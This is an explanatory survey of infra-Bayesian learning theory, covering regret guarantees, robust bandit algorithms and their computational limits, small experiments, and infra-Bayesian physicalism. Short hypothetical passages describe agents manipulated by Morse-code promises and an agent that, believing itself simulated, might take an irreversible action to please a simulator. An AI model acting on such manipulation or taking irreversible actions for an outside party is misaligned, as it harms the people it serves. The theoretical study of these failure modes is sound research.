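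Even with a larger hypothesis class, an agent can fail on simple sequences outside it. A hypothesis with two states can describe the alternating sequence, so an agent that learns all communicating finite-state hypotheses will handle it. Such an agent can still fail on a sequence with a 1 in every *square-free* position and a 0 elsewhere. (A number is square-free if no square above 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1110111001.) Every finite-state hypothesis gives this sequence a vanishing chance of continuing for long, so taking Y throughout it adds almost nothing to the regret. This failure matters more than failure on a random string, which the world would hardly ever produce, because the square-free numbers follow a simple rule that a real process might well follow too.

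An infra-Bayesian agent can have the same fault. Suppose that the agent now loses 10 for each 1, in addition to the loss from its action, and that each law allows a range of probabilities for a 1, the same for both actions. The policy that fails on 010101 still has vanishing regret under every such law. If the law caps the probability of a 1 at 99% or less, Murphy cannot keep the alternation going for more than about 200 turns on average. If the cap is higher, Murphy can make the agent lose at least 9.9 per turn by producing 1s as often as possible. Murphy would then never choose alternation, because the agent would lose only 6 per turn, 5 from the 1s and 1 from taking Y.

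(If a law could restrict the observations more tightly after X than after Y, Murphy might gain by keeping the agent on Y, and this particular policy would no longer count as a learner. A more careful policy would still fail in the same way. It could try X now and then when a 1 was due, and adopt a standard learning rule once the pattern broke.)

### How a partial law removes a failure

The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage on the square-free sequence because it can use a law that describes only some of the bits. Matolcsi's example is "every fourth and ninth bit is 0", meaning that the bit is 0 in every position divisible by 4 or by 9.

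The share of positions divisible by neither 4 nor 9 is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) = 2/3, and the share of square-free positions is 6/π², or about 0.608. Suppose the agent takes Y for as long as it sees the square-free sequence and X otherwise. Murphy has two main options, with these average losses per turn in the long run:

| Murphy's choice | Loss from 1s | Loss from taking Y | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
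| A 1 wherever the law allows | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| The square-free sequence | 6.08 | 1 | 7.08 |

By producing the square-free sequence, Murphy gives up about 0.59 per turn and gains 1. The agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least 7.08, but it could have guaranteed 6.67 by always taking X. Its regret stays at least 0.41 however much time it has, so an agent that learns a class containing this law cannot have this fault, even though none of its laws fully describes the sequence.

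The law has to be close enough to the truth, though, that any good luck it doesn't account for is worth less than the mistake it is supposed to prevent. "Every fourth bit is 0" would not be enough, since Murphy could then put 1s in 75% of positions and would give up 1.42 per turn to gain 1. If the loss from Y were 0.5 instead of 1, even the original law would be too loose.

Matolcsi thought the theory's main hope was a class of laws small enough for the agent to represent, yet rich enough that some law in it approximates any environment the agent is likely to meet. By 2023 nobody had described such a class, and Matolcsi was unsure what "likely to meet" would mean.

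### Morse-code messages

These examples allow any policy with low regret. A stricter approach is to consider only the policy that does best under the agent's prior, but this does not always help either.

Suppose again that the agent loses 1 point each time it takes action Y and 10 points each time it observes a 1, in a world where its actions have no effect on the observations. A Bayesian agent gives some probability to hypotheses under which Y makes 0s more common. It experiments and finds no connection. Then it notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code, with a promise of 1,000 turns of 0s if it takes Y until turn 1,000. The agent obeys, but no reward comes. A new message contains an apology and a similar promise about turn 10,000.

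With a sufficiently odd prior, the agent believes every message, because only hypotheses in which the promise is kept made the messages at all likely. On turn t it compares a loss of 1 now with a saving of 10 on about turn 10t, which it considers at least 50% likely. Obeying seems worthwhile as long as 5γ⁹ᵗ is greater than 1, which holds until t is about ln 5 / (9(1 − γ)), or 18% of the agent's effective lifespan of 1/(1 − γ) turns. The wasted turns add about 0.16 to L however close γ is to 1. The class of hypotheses can still be learnable, since every promise concerns a finite number of turns, but it doesn't include the true world.

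An infra-Bayesian can fall for the same trick. Suppose every law it has that requires Morse code also requires Murphy to keep the promises. The agent reasons that if Murphy were free to choose the bits, they would all be 1s, so the messages must come from a law that forces Murphy to send them and to keep the promises, and it therefore takes Y.

A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but such a prior might also help the Bayesian. Matolcsi's essay cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff's predictor. If every even bit of a sequence is 0, the probability the predictor assigns to 0 on those bits goes to 1, even if no computer could generate the odd bits. A Bayesian with that prior can therefore learn "every second bit is 0", the standard example of what infra-Bayesianism is for. The 2011 paper left open whether the predictor would also learn that the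 even bits are 0 only 80% of the time. The theorem concerns prediction, not action, and Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. So infra-Bayesianism may still have an advantage for agents that someone could build, but the example does not establish it.

### The hot stove

People learn not to touch a hot stove without understanding the rest of the world, and infra-Bayesianism should be able to explain how. Suppose an agent has learned that touching the stove adds 1 to its loss each turn, and its law allows everything else to add up to 10. If it never touches the stove, its worst-case loss is 10 per turn. If everything else in fact adds only 5, the agent can touch the stove every turn, lose 6 per turn, and still do better than its guarantee.

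Matolcsi imagined how this might look to the agent. When it rains and the agent stubs its toe, the world seems as hostile as it expected, so it leaves the stove alone. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. It has no plan for so much unexplained luck, so it celebrates by touching the stove. Matolcsi admitted the story was a little unfair, because the guarantee fails only if the luck goes well beyond what any of the agent's laws can account for.

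One suggested remedy is a set of laws under which the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c, for many values of c. The difficulty is choosing the period to average over. A law might require at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations would break every law of this kind. An average over the agent's whole life depends on γ, and laws that depend on γ can make a class unlearnable. For example, if under one law the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, the agent could test that law only by spending half its life touching the stove.

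In the comments on the essay, Kosoy replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring. Kosoy argued that a learner has to investigate whether touching the stove is sometimes good, and that people who played with chemicals may have looked as foolish before their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. Exploration explains an occasional touch, but the guarantee here would let the agent touch the stove on every turn. In the proof for robust bandits, by contrast, the experiments become rarer and rarer. Matolcsi made a similar objection, that the agent had already learned that the stove burns and lost its reason to avoid it because of unrelated good weather.

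Kosoy agreed that a limit on regret does not rule this out, but thought that a natural algorithm would behave better. For example, an algorithm might repeatedly choose a hypothesis that fits its observations and follow the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so, provided that the "best policy" was itself sensible.

To make "sensible" precise, Kosoy proposed that the learner should converge to a *robustly optimal* policy for the true law, meaning a limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the law. Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal because several laws can be true at once. Suppose one law allows any observations, while under a more specific law, an action with a small penalty leads to good observations. If the second law is true, so is the first. The robustly optimal policy for the first never takes the penalized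 action, but a robustly optimal policy for the second may take it, and in general no policy is optimal for both.

Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove sometimes. With a rich enough prior, it can never be certain that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it never finally learns that the stove always burns. This position is coherent, but accepting it means giving up the everyday expectation that someone who burns a hand once will then leave the stove alone.

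Kosoy was more optimistic about finding a prior that is both rich and practical. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computing time almost works, and is impractical only because finding solutions is conjectured to be harder than checking them (P ≠ NP). Simple deep learning algorithms also do well in many different areas, and Kosoy expects this to have a mathematical explanation, probably involving such a prior. An agent could also represent hypotheses symbolically, as people do, which would let it consider more of them. These are reasons to look for a suitable class of laws, but they do not yet supply one.

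### Traps

A trap is an action whose bad consequences can never be undone, and neither theory provides a rule for handling traps. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under one, taking action A on the first turn means no loss from then on, and taking B means the maximum loss forever. Under the other, the results are reversed. However the agent chooses, even at random, its regret under one of the hypotheses is at least half the maximum, and nothing it learns later can reduce that regret. The same bound holds for an infra-Bayesian agent, because an ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets each contain one distribution.

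Kosoy's theorem about hidden states avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always return to any state. When an agent may face traps, its behavior depends entirely on its prior. It may repeat one safe action all its life to avoid dying, or be confident enough to take an action that kills it early on. Matolcsi regarded this as the most serious gap in AIXI as a model of a real agent, and noted that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to fill it. As of 2023, Kosoy had some ideas for a separate theory but had not developed them. The guarantees therefore do not cover irreversible mistakes, the ones a safety argument most needs to cover.

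### Matolcsi's verdict and what has changed since

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees were "pretty weak" but that the theory might plausibly be a step towards better ones. He was more critical in a less technical companion review, dated 28 February 2023, where he reported many definitions and conjectures but very few results of the form "infra-Bayesian agents have this desirable property, and AIXI does not". He thought this unsurprising, because the problems were hard and essentially two people had worked on them for a few years. But he advised newcomers to try their own approach before spending months on the formalism.

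Matolcsi's review also expressed doubt that the theory would matter even if it succeeded. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be messy collections of heuristics, about as close to an ideal agent as Napoleon was, and argued that knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decisions differ would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements. Dewey had made the same complaint about relevance in 2017, but Matolcsi made it after trying to work on the theory. In April 2023, Matolcsi added in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that, under one further assumption, an infra-Bayesian agent cannot treat any event as worse than nothing happening.

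According to the review, Kosoy agreed that there was not yet strong evidence that the approach would be fruitful, but thought it was the best available and that working out the mathematics would teach people more than informal argument. In the discussion below the review, Kosoy pointed to repeated games that resemble Newcomb's problem. In some of them, an ordinary reinforcement learner never settles on the best policy, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably does if the game is pseudocausal. This is one definite advantage over the older theory, although it sets a standard for algorithms to meet and does not provide an efficient one.

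Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Kosoy's work on how fast an agent can learn a robust bandit, which Matolcsi had mentioned when it was unpublished, came out as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In the comments on *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi had said there was not much research yet on how much computation the approach needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one special case. The review had found only preliminary results on games between infra-Bayesian agents. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* argues that two such agents will typically reach an outcome that neither can improve on without harming the other, but the argument is an informal sketch for a toy model without random hypotheses.

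The work on robust bandits cannot settle the question of traps, because nothing an agent does in a bandit limits what it can do later. It also leaves the problem of the stove unsolved, because Kosoy and Pathak still measure regret against the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. When the environment is better than that worst case, a learner can miss some of the extra reward without adding to its regret.

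## How fast, and at what computing cost, can an infra-Bayesian agent learn?

An agent whose average regret goes to zero may still need too many rounds, or too much computing time per decision, to be practical. Kosoy has worked on both problems since 2024, with Appel and later with Vinayak Pathak, mostly for robust bandits. They have good bounds on the number of rounds for a fairly wide class of problems. They also have one computationally efficient algorithm, and proofs that several problems close to the one it solves are intractable.

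### The game, round by round

A robust bandit consists of a set of options, or *arms*, a set of possible outcomes, a class of laws, and a known rule that gives the reward for each arm and outcome. Murphy secretly picks one law from the class. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. Murphy sees the arm and picks any distribution that the law allows for it.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.
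4. The learner collects the reward for that arm and outcome.

An arm's guaranteed value is the lowest expected reward that the law allows for it. If V* is the guaranteed value of the best arm under the true law, the regret is

R(T) = T × V* − the expected total reward over T rounds.

This is the earlier definition with rewards in place of losses. The learner needs 100 times as many rounds to make its average regret ten times smaller if R(T) grows like √T, and 1,000 times as many if R(T) grows like T^(2/3).

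With only a few arms, an older algorithm called Exp3 is enough. Its total reward is nearly as high as that of the best single arm, whatever rewards an adversary sets, and that arm averages at least V* per round. But Exp3's regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so it doesn't help when there are infinitely many.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis, has an example about traffic lights. People in one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Each day a controller sets how long the lights stay red and green at the two crossings, and its reward is minus the total waiting time. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights, so under the law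 Murphy chooses it.

The usual bandit models do not fit this problem. One requires each arm's expected reward to stay the same from day to day. Another lets rewards change arbitrarily over time but, when there are infinitely many arms, requires them to depend on the arm in some regular way. That condition would fail if, for example, drivers all switched to the cinema once a red light exceeded some length. The robust model requires only that the set of distributions Murphy can choose from depend on the arm in a regular way.

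### Learning by optimism

Kosoy's main theorem in the thesis covers laws that constrain only the average outcome, with linear equations. The averages that a law allows for an arm then form a flat slice through the set of outcomes, like a chord across a disc. The theorem also assumes that a fixed number of parameters, D, can specify any law in the class, and that the reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.

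The algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of laws that are still plausible. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeatedly plays that law's best arm. The true law is almost certainly in the set, so the chosen law's guaranteed value is at least V*. If the chosen law allows the average outcome, the learner's average reward is at least that guaranteed value. If not, the learner has evidence against the law. IUCB keeps playing the same arm until the evidence is strong enough to remove a large part of the set, and then chooses again. It can repeat this only a limited number of times before the remaining laws are nearly indistinguishable.

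With W equations in each law, the regret is at most about

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √T

ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that hardly grows with T. The number of arms does not appear.

The parameter S measures how sharply the slices cut the edge of the outcome set, and it is close to 0 when a slice barely grazes the set. In a disc of radius 1, a chord 0.98 from the centre has a half-length of about 0.20, while a chord 0.995 from the centre has a half-length of only 0.10. A learner that mistakes one chord for the other has misplaced it by 0.015 but is wrong by a factor of two about how far Murphy can go. The same error near the centre changes the half-length by about 0.0001. The parameter R resembles a condition number, the standard measure of how much a system of equations can magnify small errors.

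Kosoy also proved that some dependence on S and R is unavoidable. In one family of laws, the arms are points on a sphere in k dimensions and S may be as small as about 1/T. Every learner then has regret of at least about T^((k−3)/(k−1)), which is T^0.9 for k = 21. In another family, where R may be as large as about T^(3/2), regret grows in proportion to T, so average regret never falls.

The first family also shows why the theorem requires equations. As S goes to 0, its laws turn into inequalities of the form "the average is on this side of a line", and no single power of T below 1 bounds the regret in every dimension. Matolcsi's law, under which observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31%, is also an inequality of this sort, but it caused no trouble because there were only two actions.

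Regret grows only like (log T)/g if, for every law in the class, the best arm's worst expected reward exceeds the best expected reward of every inferior arm by at least a margin g. Kosoy applied a version of this result to repeated two-player games with unknown payoffs, where the earlier bounds had all grown like √T.

Kosoy acknowledges that the main bound in the thesis is not the best possible. Ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm, are a special case. For these, the theorem gives regret of about D²√T, but Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had already achieved D√T in 2008. With 100 parameters, the theorem's bound is 100 times larger. Kosoy also left open how a computer could find the most promising law in the set, which IUCB has to do every time it changes arms.

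### Which problems can an agent learn at all?

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers a much wider range of problems. It adapts the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose an agent has a belief about what each action leads to, and picks its actions at random with certain probabilities. Some other hypotheses predict nearly the same observations for those actions, so the agent would take a long time to notice if one of them were true instead. The coefficient is the most the agent could lose per round under any of these hypotheses, if it chooses the probabilities to make that maximum loss as small as possible. When the coefficient is low, an agent with a false belief either does well anyway or soon discovers the error.

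A number ε sets how close the predictions must be, and the coefficient shrinks as ε does. For laws, closeness is asymmetric. A law that allows any probability of heads from 0.2 to 0.8 can imitate a belief that the probability is exactly 0.5, but a law that fixes it at 0.5 cannot imitate a belief that allows the whole range. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the belief's distributions lie outside the law's set. They also replace the sharp cut-off at ε with a gradual one, because they could not bound the regret under laws just beyond it.

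They proved that if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, an algorithm exists whose regret grows more slowly than T^p for some p below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no such algorithm exists. This determines which problems are learnable at a power-law rate, a stricter standard than average regret going to zero, but not the exact rate. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

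The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea partly inspired by the work on logical induction. Each law has a bettor who makes money if the law is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. These bettors can't correct every overestimate. Suppose the true law is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. If the arm pays 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the law, so this bettor has nothing to bet against, but the agent keeps earning less than predicted. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist who makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets prices to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning, and neither kind of error can last long.

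For linear robust bandits with finitely many actions and observations, this method reduces the factor of D² to D, which removes the excess that Kosoy pointed out in the thesis. It also extends to reinforcement learning in which a law gives a credal set for the next state and reward after each action. With s states, a actions and episodes of h steps, the regret over T episodes is at most about h√(s³aT). The best earlier bound grew faster with T, as T^(2/3), but depended less heavily on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and adjusting for a difference in how the two results limit rewards, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds about s⁷a, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

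Like the bandit results, this theorem does not cover traps, because every episode starts from the same state. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret in this setting.

### Hypotheses that predict a set of labels

Partial hypotheses are also useful for prediction, where the learner takes no actions and only labels items one after another. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers hypotheses that give a set of admissible labels for each item. The learner may also name several labels. Its prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and contains no label that the true hypothesis rules out. The second condition stops the learner from succeeding simply by naming every label. For example, if the true hypothesis allows a, e and i, and the next letter is e, then "a or e"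 is correct, "a or i" is wrong because it leaves out e, and "e or x" is wrong because the hypothesis rules out x.

Kosoy proved that for every class of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes over N items is, up to logarithmic factors, either constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N. An appendix to *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers a variant in which the learner names a single label and succeeds if the true hypothesis allows it. An algorithm limits the total number of mistakes for any finite class of hypotheses, and another version works when the class grows over time. Kosoy and Pathak regard this variant as the prediction counterpart of robust bandits, because in both the learner is compared with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not which of the allowed outcomes will occur.

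### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In the case that Kosoy and Pathak solved, the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls. The reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome, and a law is a set of linear equations connecting the arm with the average outcome.

In a small example, the arm is a number x between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, with a reward of y₁ + y₂/2. Suppose the true law fixes the average of y₁ at 0.6x and leaves y₂ open. If the learner plays x = 1, y₁ averages 0.6, and Murphy can push y₂ down to −0.8, where the point reaches the edge of the disc. The guaranteed value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. No other arm guarantees as much, and x = −1 guarantees only −1. The learner knows the reward rule but not that y₁ averages 0.6x.

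Kosoy and Pathak combine the arm and the average outcome in one vector, here (1, x, y₁, y₂). The vectors that satisfy the law's equations form a subspace, with three dimensions out of four in this example. The learner has to discover this subspace, or at least the part of it that Murphy uses. If Murphy always kept y₂ at 0, the learner would never discover that y₂ could vary, and would not need to.

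Without noise, every surprising outcome would reveal a new direction in the subspace. Noise makes any single outcome weak evidence, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has good evidence for and thin in the others. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball and only grows. IUCB starts with every law and rules some out, whereas this learner starts by assuming that Murphy can do almost nothing and adds possibilities as Murphy uses them. This is also optimistic, because an arm's worst case looks better when Murphy has fewer options.

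The simpler of their two algorithms plays one arm at a time in blocks of n rounds. If some arm has no average outcomes within the ellipsoid, the algorithm plays that arm, since any result will be informative. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst average outcome within the ellipsoid is best. At the end of the block, it averages the n outcomes and, if the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

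A block that ends in a stretch can add regret proportional to n, but there are only about log n such blocks, because each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor and the volume is bounded. In the remaining blocks, the average outcome was one the learner had already allowed for, so its reward per round was at least V*, apart from an error of about 1/√n due to noise. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is about n + T/√n. The best choice of n is T^(2/3), which makes the total about T^(2/3).

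Choosing an arm is the difficult computation, because the learner has to find the arm that maximizes a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization problem with nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. The problem is not convex, but Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that a computer can solve problems of this kind to any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed.

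This algorithm wastes rounds, since it finishes every block even if the first few outcomes are far outside the ellipsoid. The improved algorithm has a *stopping rule* that can end a block early. Let p(x, y) measure how far an arm and outcome are from the centre of the ellipsoid, so that p is 1 on its surface and larger outside. Each arm's score is now

the minimum of r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y) over all possible outcomes y

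where r is the reward and λ is a number to be chosen. Murphy may now use any outcome in the ball, but the more surprising an outcome is, the less it counts against the arm, because the learner would gain information from it. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and updates the average outcome ȳ after every round. It ends the block, and stretches the ellipsoid, once m × p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where m is the number of rounds in the block so far. If the average is far outside the ellipsoid, this happens almost at once. If the average is well inside, the block can go on for a long time.

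A block of m rounds now adds at most about λ + m/λ to the regret. There are about log T blocks, and their lengths add up to T, so the total regret is at most about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T makes this about √T, again ignoring logarithms. No learner can improve on this rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and no learner can beat √T there.

According to the paper's disclosure, Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, after months of discussing the problem with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and GPT 6. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which found the better √T bound. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, and the two revised the drafts over several rounds.

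Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the better algorithm reduces the average regret from about 0.01 per round to about 0.001. This leaves out constants and logarithms, which are large. In the example with the disc, the theorem's explicit bound is roughly 340 million after a million rounds, while a learner that played the worst arm every time would have a regret of at most 1.2 million. The bound falls below the maximum regret of such a learner only after more than a trillion rounds. The algorithm would probably do much better in practice, since proofs like this one add up worst cases at every step, but Kosoy and Pathak did not test it. The theorem establishes how regret grows and that the computation is feasible in principle, but it does not give a useful guarantee for a run of realistic length.

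### Where efficient learning stops

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. Most of their proofs concern *planning*, which means finding the best arm when the law is already known. If planning is intractable, learning is too, because an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. One could run the learner against a simulated Murphy who always gives the worst outcome that the known law allows, then pick a round at random. If the learner's regret is low, the arm it played in that round is probably close to the best.

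One of these changes is to let the arms fill a cube instead of a ball. The proof uses the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An arm assigns each point a number between −1 and 1. For every link, the law sets one coordinate of the average outcome to a small multiple of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. One further coordinate, the reward, is free. Murphy makes the reward as negative as the ball of outcomes allows, but the larger the other coordinates are, the less room there is. The learner therefore does best by making the differences as large as possible, which means giving every point either −1 or 1 so that the most links run between the two groups. Finding that arm solves the network problem.

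Planning is also NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) while the arms still fill a ball. This is a serious limitation, because the probability distributions over a finite list of results form a simplex, and a finite list of possible observations is the most ordinary case and the one in most examples used to explain infra-Bayesianism. Planning is NP-hard even when both sets are balls if the coefficients of the outcome in the law's equations can vary with the arm. Kosoy's thesis allowed such laws, so its bound on the number of rounds still applies to them. But no efficient algorithm can achieve a comparable rate for all of them unless NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms, possibly randomized ones.

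Some changes still leave the learner with a workable algorithm. If the arms fill a simplex and the outcomes fill a ball, for example, the learner can run Exp3 on just the corners of the simplex.

Easy planning does not guarantee easy learning, either. In Kosoy and Pathak's counterexample, there are n people, and the arms and the laws both correspond to groups of k people. Each outcome gives every pair of people a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average score of the pairs in the group the learner picked. Under the true law, every pair within a secret group must score 1, and Murphy chooses the scores of the other pairs. Anyone who knows the law can plan at once by picking the secret group.

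Suppose Murphy takes a network of acquaintances and always scores pairs who know each other 1 and all other pairs 0. If the network contains a group of k people who all know each other, these scores are consistent with a law whose secret group is that one. The learner must then find such a group to keep its regret low, because every other group contains at least one pair with a score of 0. Finding one is the clique problem, another standard NP-hard problem. The learner sees the whole network after the first round, so its only obstacle is computing time.

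Kosoy and Pathak's definition of efficiency requires regret to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem multiplied by T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0. Without this bound, a slow learner could always qualify as efficient by postponing its long calculations until so many rounds had passed that the computing time was small by comparison. A learner that waits too long has too much regret to meet the bound.

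### Experiments with a working agent

Nobody has reported running any of these learners. However, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small implementation of the decision and update rules, for problems with a few outcomes and no states. The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, the corner points of the full set, and updates each one with the offset rule. In a check on four two-armed bandits, the agent was given a single a-measure and behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

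The first real comparison uses two arms that pay 1 or 0. The chance of a payment can change every round, but it stays between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here, so it would keep playing the second arm forever even if the first paid 70% of the time and the second 40%.

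They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box, a possible $10 in the opaque one, and an imperfect predictor. Taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched its choice at that threshold. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule, not its learning. An agent following evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, so it would also take one box when the predictor is accurate, though Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

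The most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 70% arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The published figures imply that this chance is 1% and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and plans for the worse case. Aryal and colleagues call this a trap bandit, but the agent can change arms after a disaster and carry on, so it is not a trap in the sense used so far. The results below are for Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

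| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, but far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. Thompson sampling is a standard way of exploring in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. It hardly helps the misinformed Bayesian, which still has a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

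When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times the Bayesian's. Each wrong choice in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent played the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. On average, this caution adds more regret than it prevents. Even if the Bayesian played the dangerous arm in every round of every risky world, its average regret would rise by only 9.6, because only 1% of the worlds are risky.

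These results support the title only in a narrow sense. An agent that maximizes its worst case should do well in the worst case, and the experiments confirm that the code does this. The experimenters deliberately gave wrong priors to the Bayesian agents that lost by a wide margin. Robust reinforcement learning, an established field whose methods also plan for the worst case, would have been a more demanding comparison, but Aryal and colleagues discuss those methods without testing any of them. The trap bandit runs also don't test the problem that infra-Bayesianism was meant to solve, because every agent's hypotheses always included the true world.

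The agent's regret also grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. This does not contradict the theorems, because the experiments measure regret against someone who knows the actual world, not against the worst case that the true law allows.

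## Has infra-Bayesianism produced a precise account of an agent inside the world it models?

In all the results so far, the agent is outside its environment, but someone can copy a real machine, unplug it or cover its camera. Soares and Fallenstein's problem of naturalized induction is how such a machine should form beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a formal answer. It defines exactly what it means for the universe to run a given program, which lets an agent find itself by looking for its own program. But the paper does not prove that such an agent learns well, and its theory restricts what the agent can want in a way that most people would reject.

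### What goes wrong for an outside observer

The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not the pixels of a particular camera. An agent that predicts its own observations therefore also needs *bridge rules*, which specify where its camera is, how the matter there determines the pixels, and how its commands move its motors. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics. If so, an agent that favours simple hypotheses about its observations is not really favouring simple physics.

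Solomonoff's predictor would learn even long rules after a modest number of mistakes, but acting can be much harder than predicting. An agent that has to guess an n-bit password needs about 2ⁿ attempts.

Such an agent also takes some strange hypotheses seriously, such as "Once all the pixels go black, the world works differently." That hypothesis is short when stated in terms of pixels but very long when stated in terms of particles, because the laws of physics are the same for the camera as for other matter. The agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count that existence as evidence for a theory, as people do when they give the theory of evolution some credit for explaining how they came to exist.

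Kosoy and Appel's most speculative worry is that a powerful agent in some hypothetical universe could simulate this agent's surroundings in a way that makes the bridge rules very short. This agent would then become confident that it was in the simulation, and might take an irreversible action to please the simulator. This would work only if the agent could predict what the simulator wanted.

### Which programs does the universe run?

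In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis covers both physics and mathematics. It is essentially a credal set over pairs of a table and a physical state. The table gives an output for every program on some list, and many tables are possible because the agent usually doesn't know the outputs in advance. Each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, so one can describe the world as atoms and another as fields.

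Suppose a robot with no memory may wake up in a red room, in a green room, in both (as two copies) or in neither. Take the program "what the robot does when it sees red", whose output is either "press the button" or "wait". According to one hypothesis, a lamp is lit with probability 90% if the output is "press the button" and 20% if it is "wait". The hypothesis places no constraint on the output and does not specify where the robot is.

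The *bridge transform* determines from this whether the universe runs the program. It adds a third item to each pair, the set of tables compatible with the physical facts. The universe is running the program if every table in that set gives the actual output, and is not running it if the set includes tables for both outputs. The added sets are valid only if replacing the actual table with others from the same set, in any systematic way, gives a result that the original hypothesis allows.

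In the example, this means that when the universe isn't running the program, changing the output must not affect the lamp, so those cases must fit within the lamp's probabilities under both outputs. They can include at most a 20% chance that the lamp is lit, the limit under "wait", and at most a 10% chance that it is dark, the limit under "press". The probability that the universe isn't running the program is therefore at most 30%. Kosoy and Appel proved that for one program with two outputs, this maximum is always 1 minus the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. Here the distance is 0.7.

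The transform never puts an upper limit on the probability that the universe is running a program, because even if the lamp behaved identically under both outputs, a closer look at its wiring might reveal a part that depends on the program.

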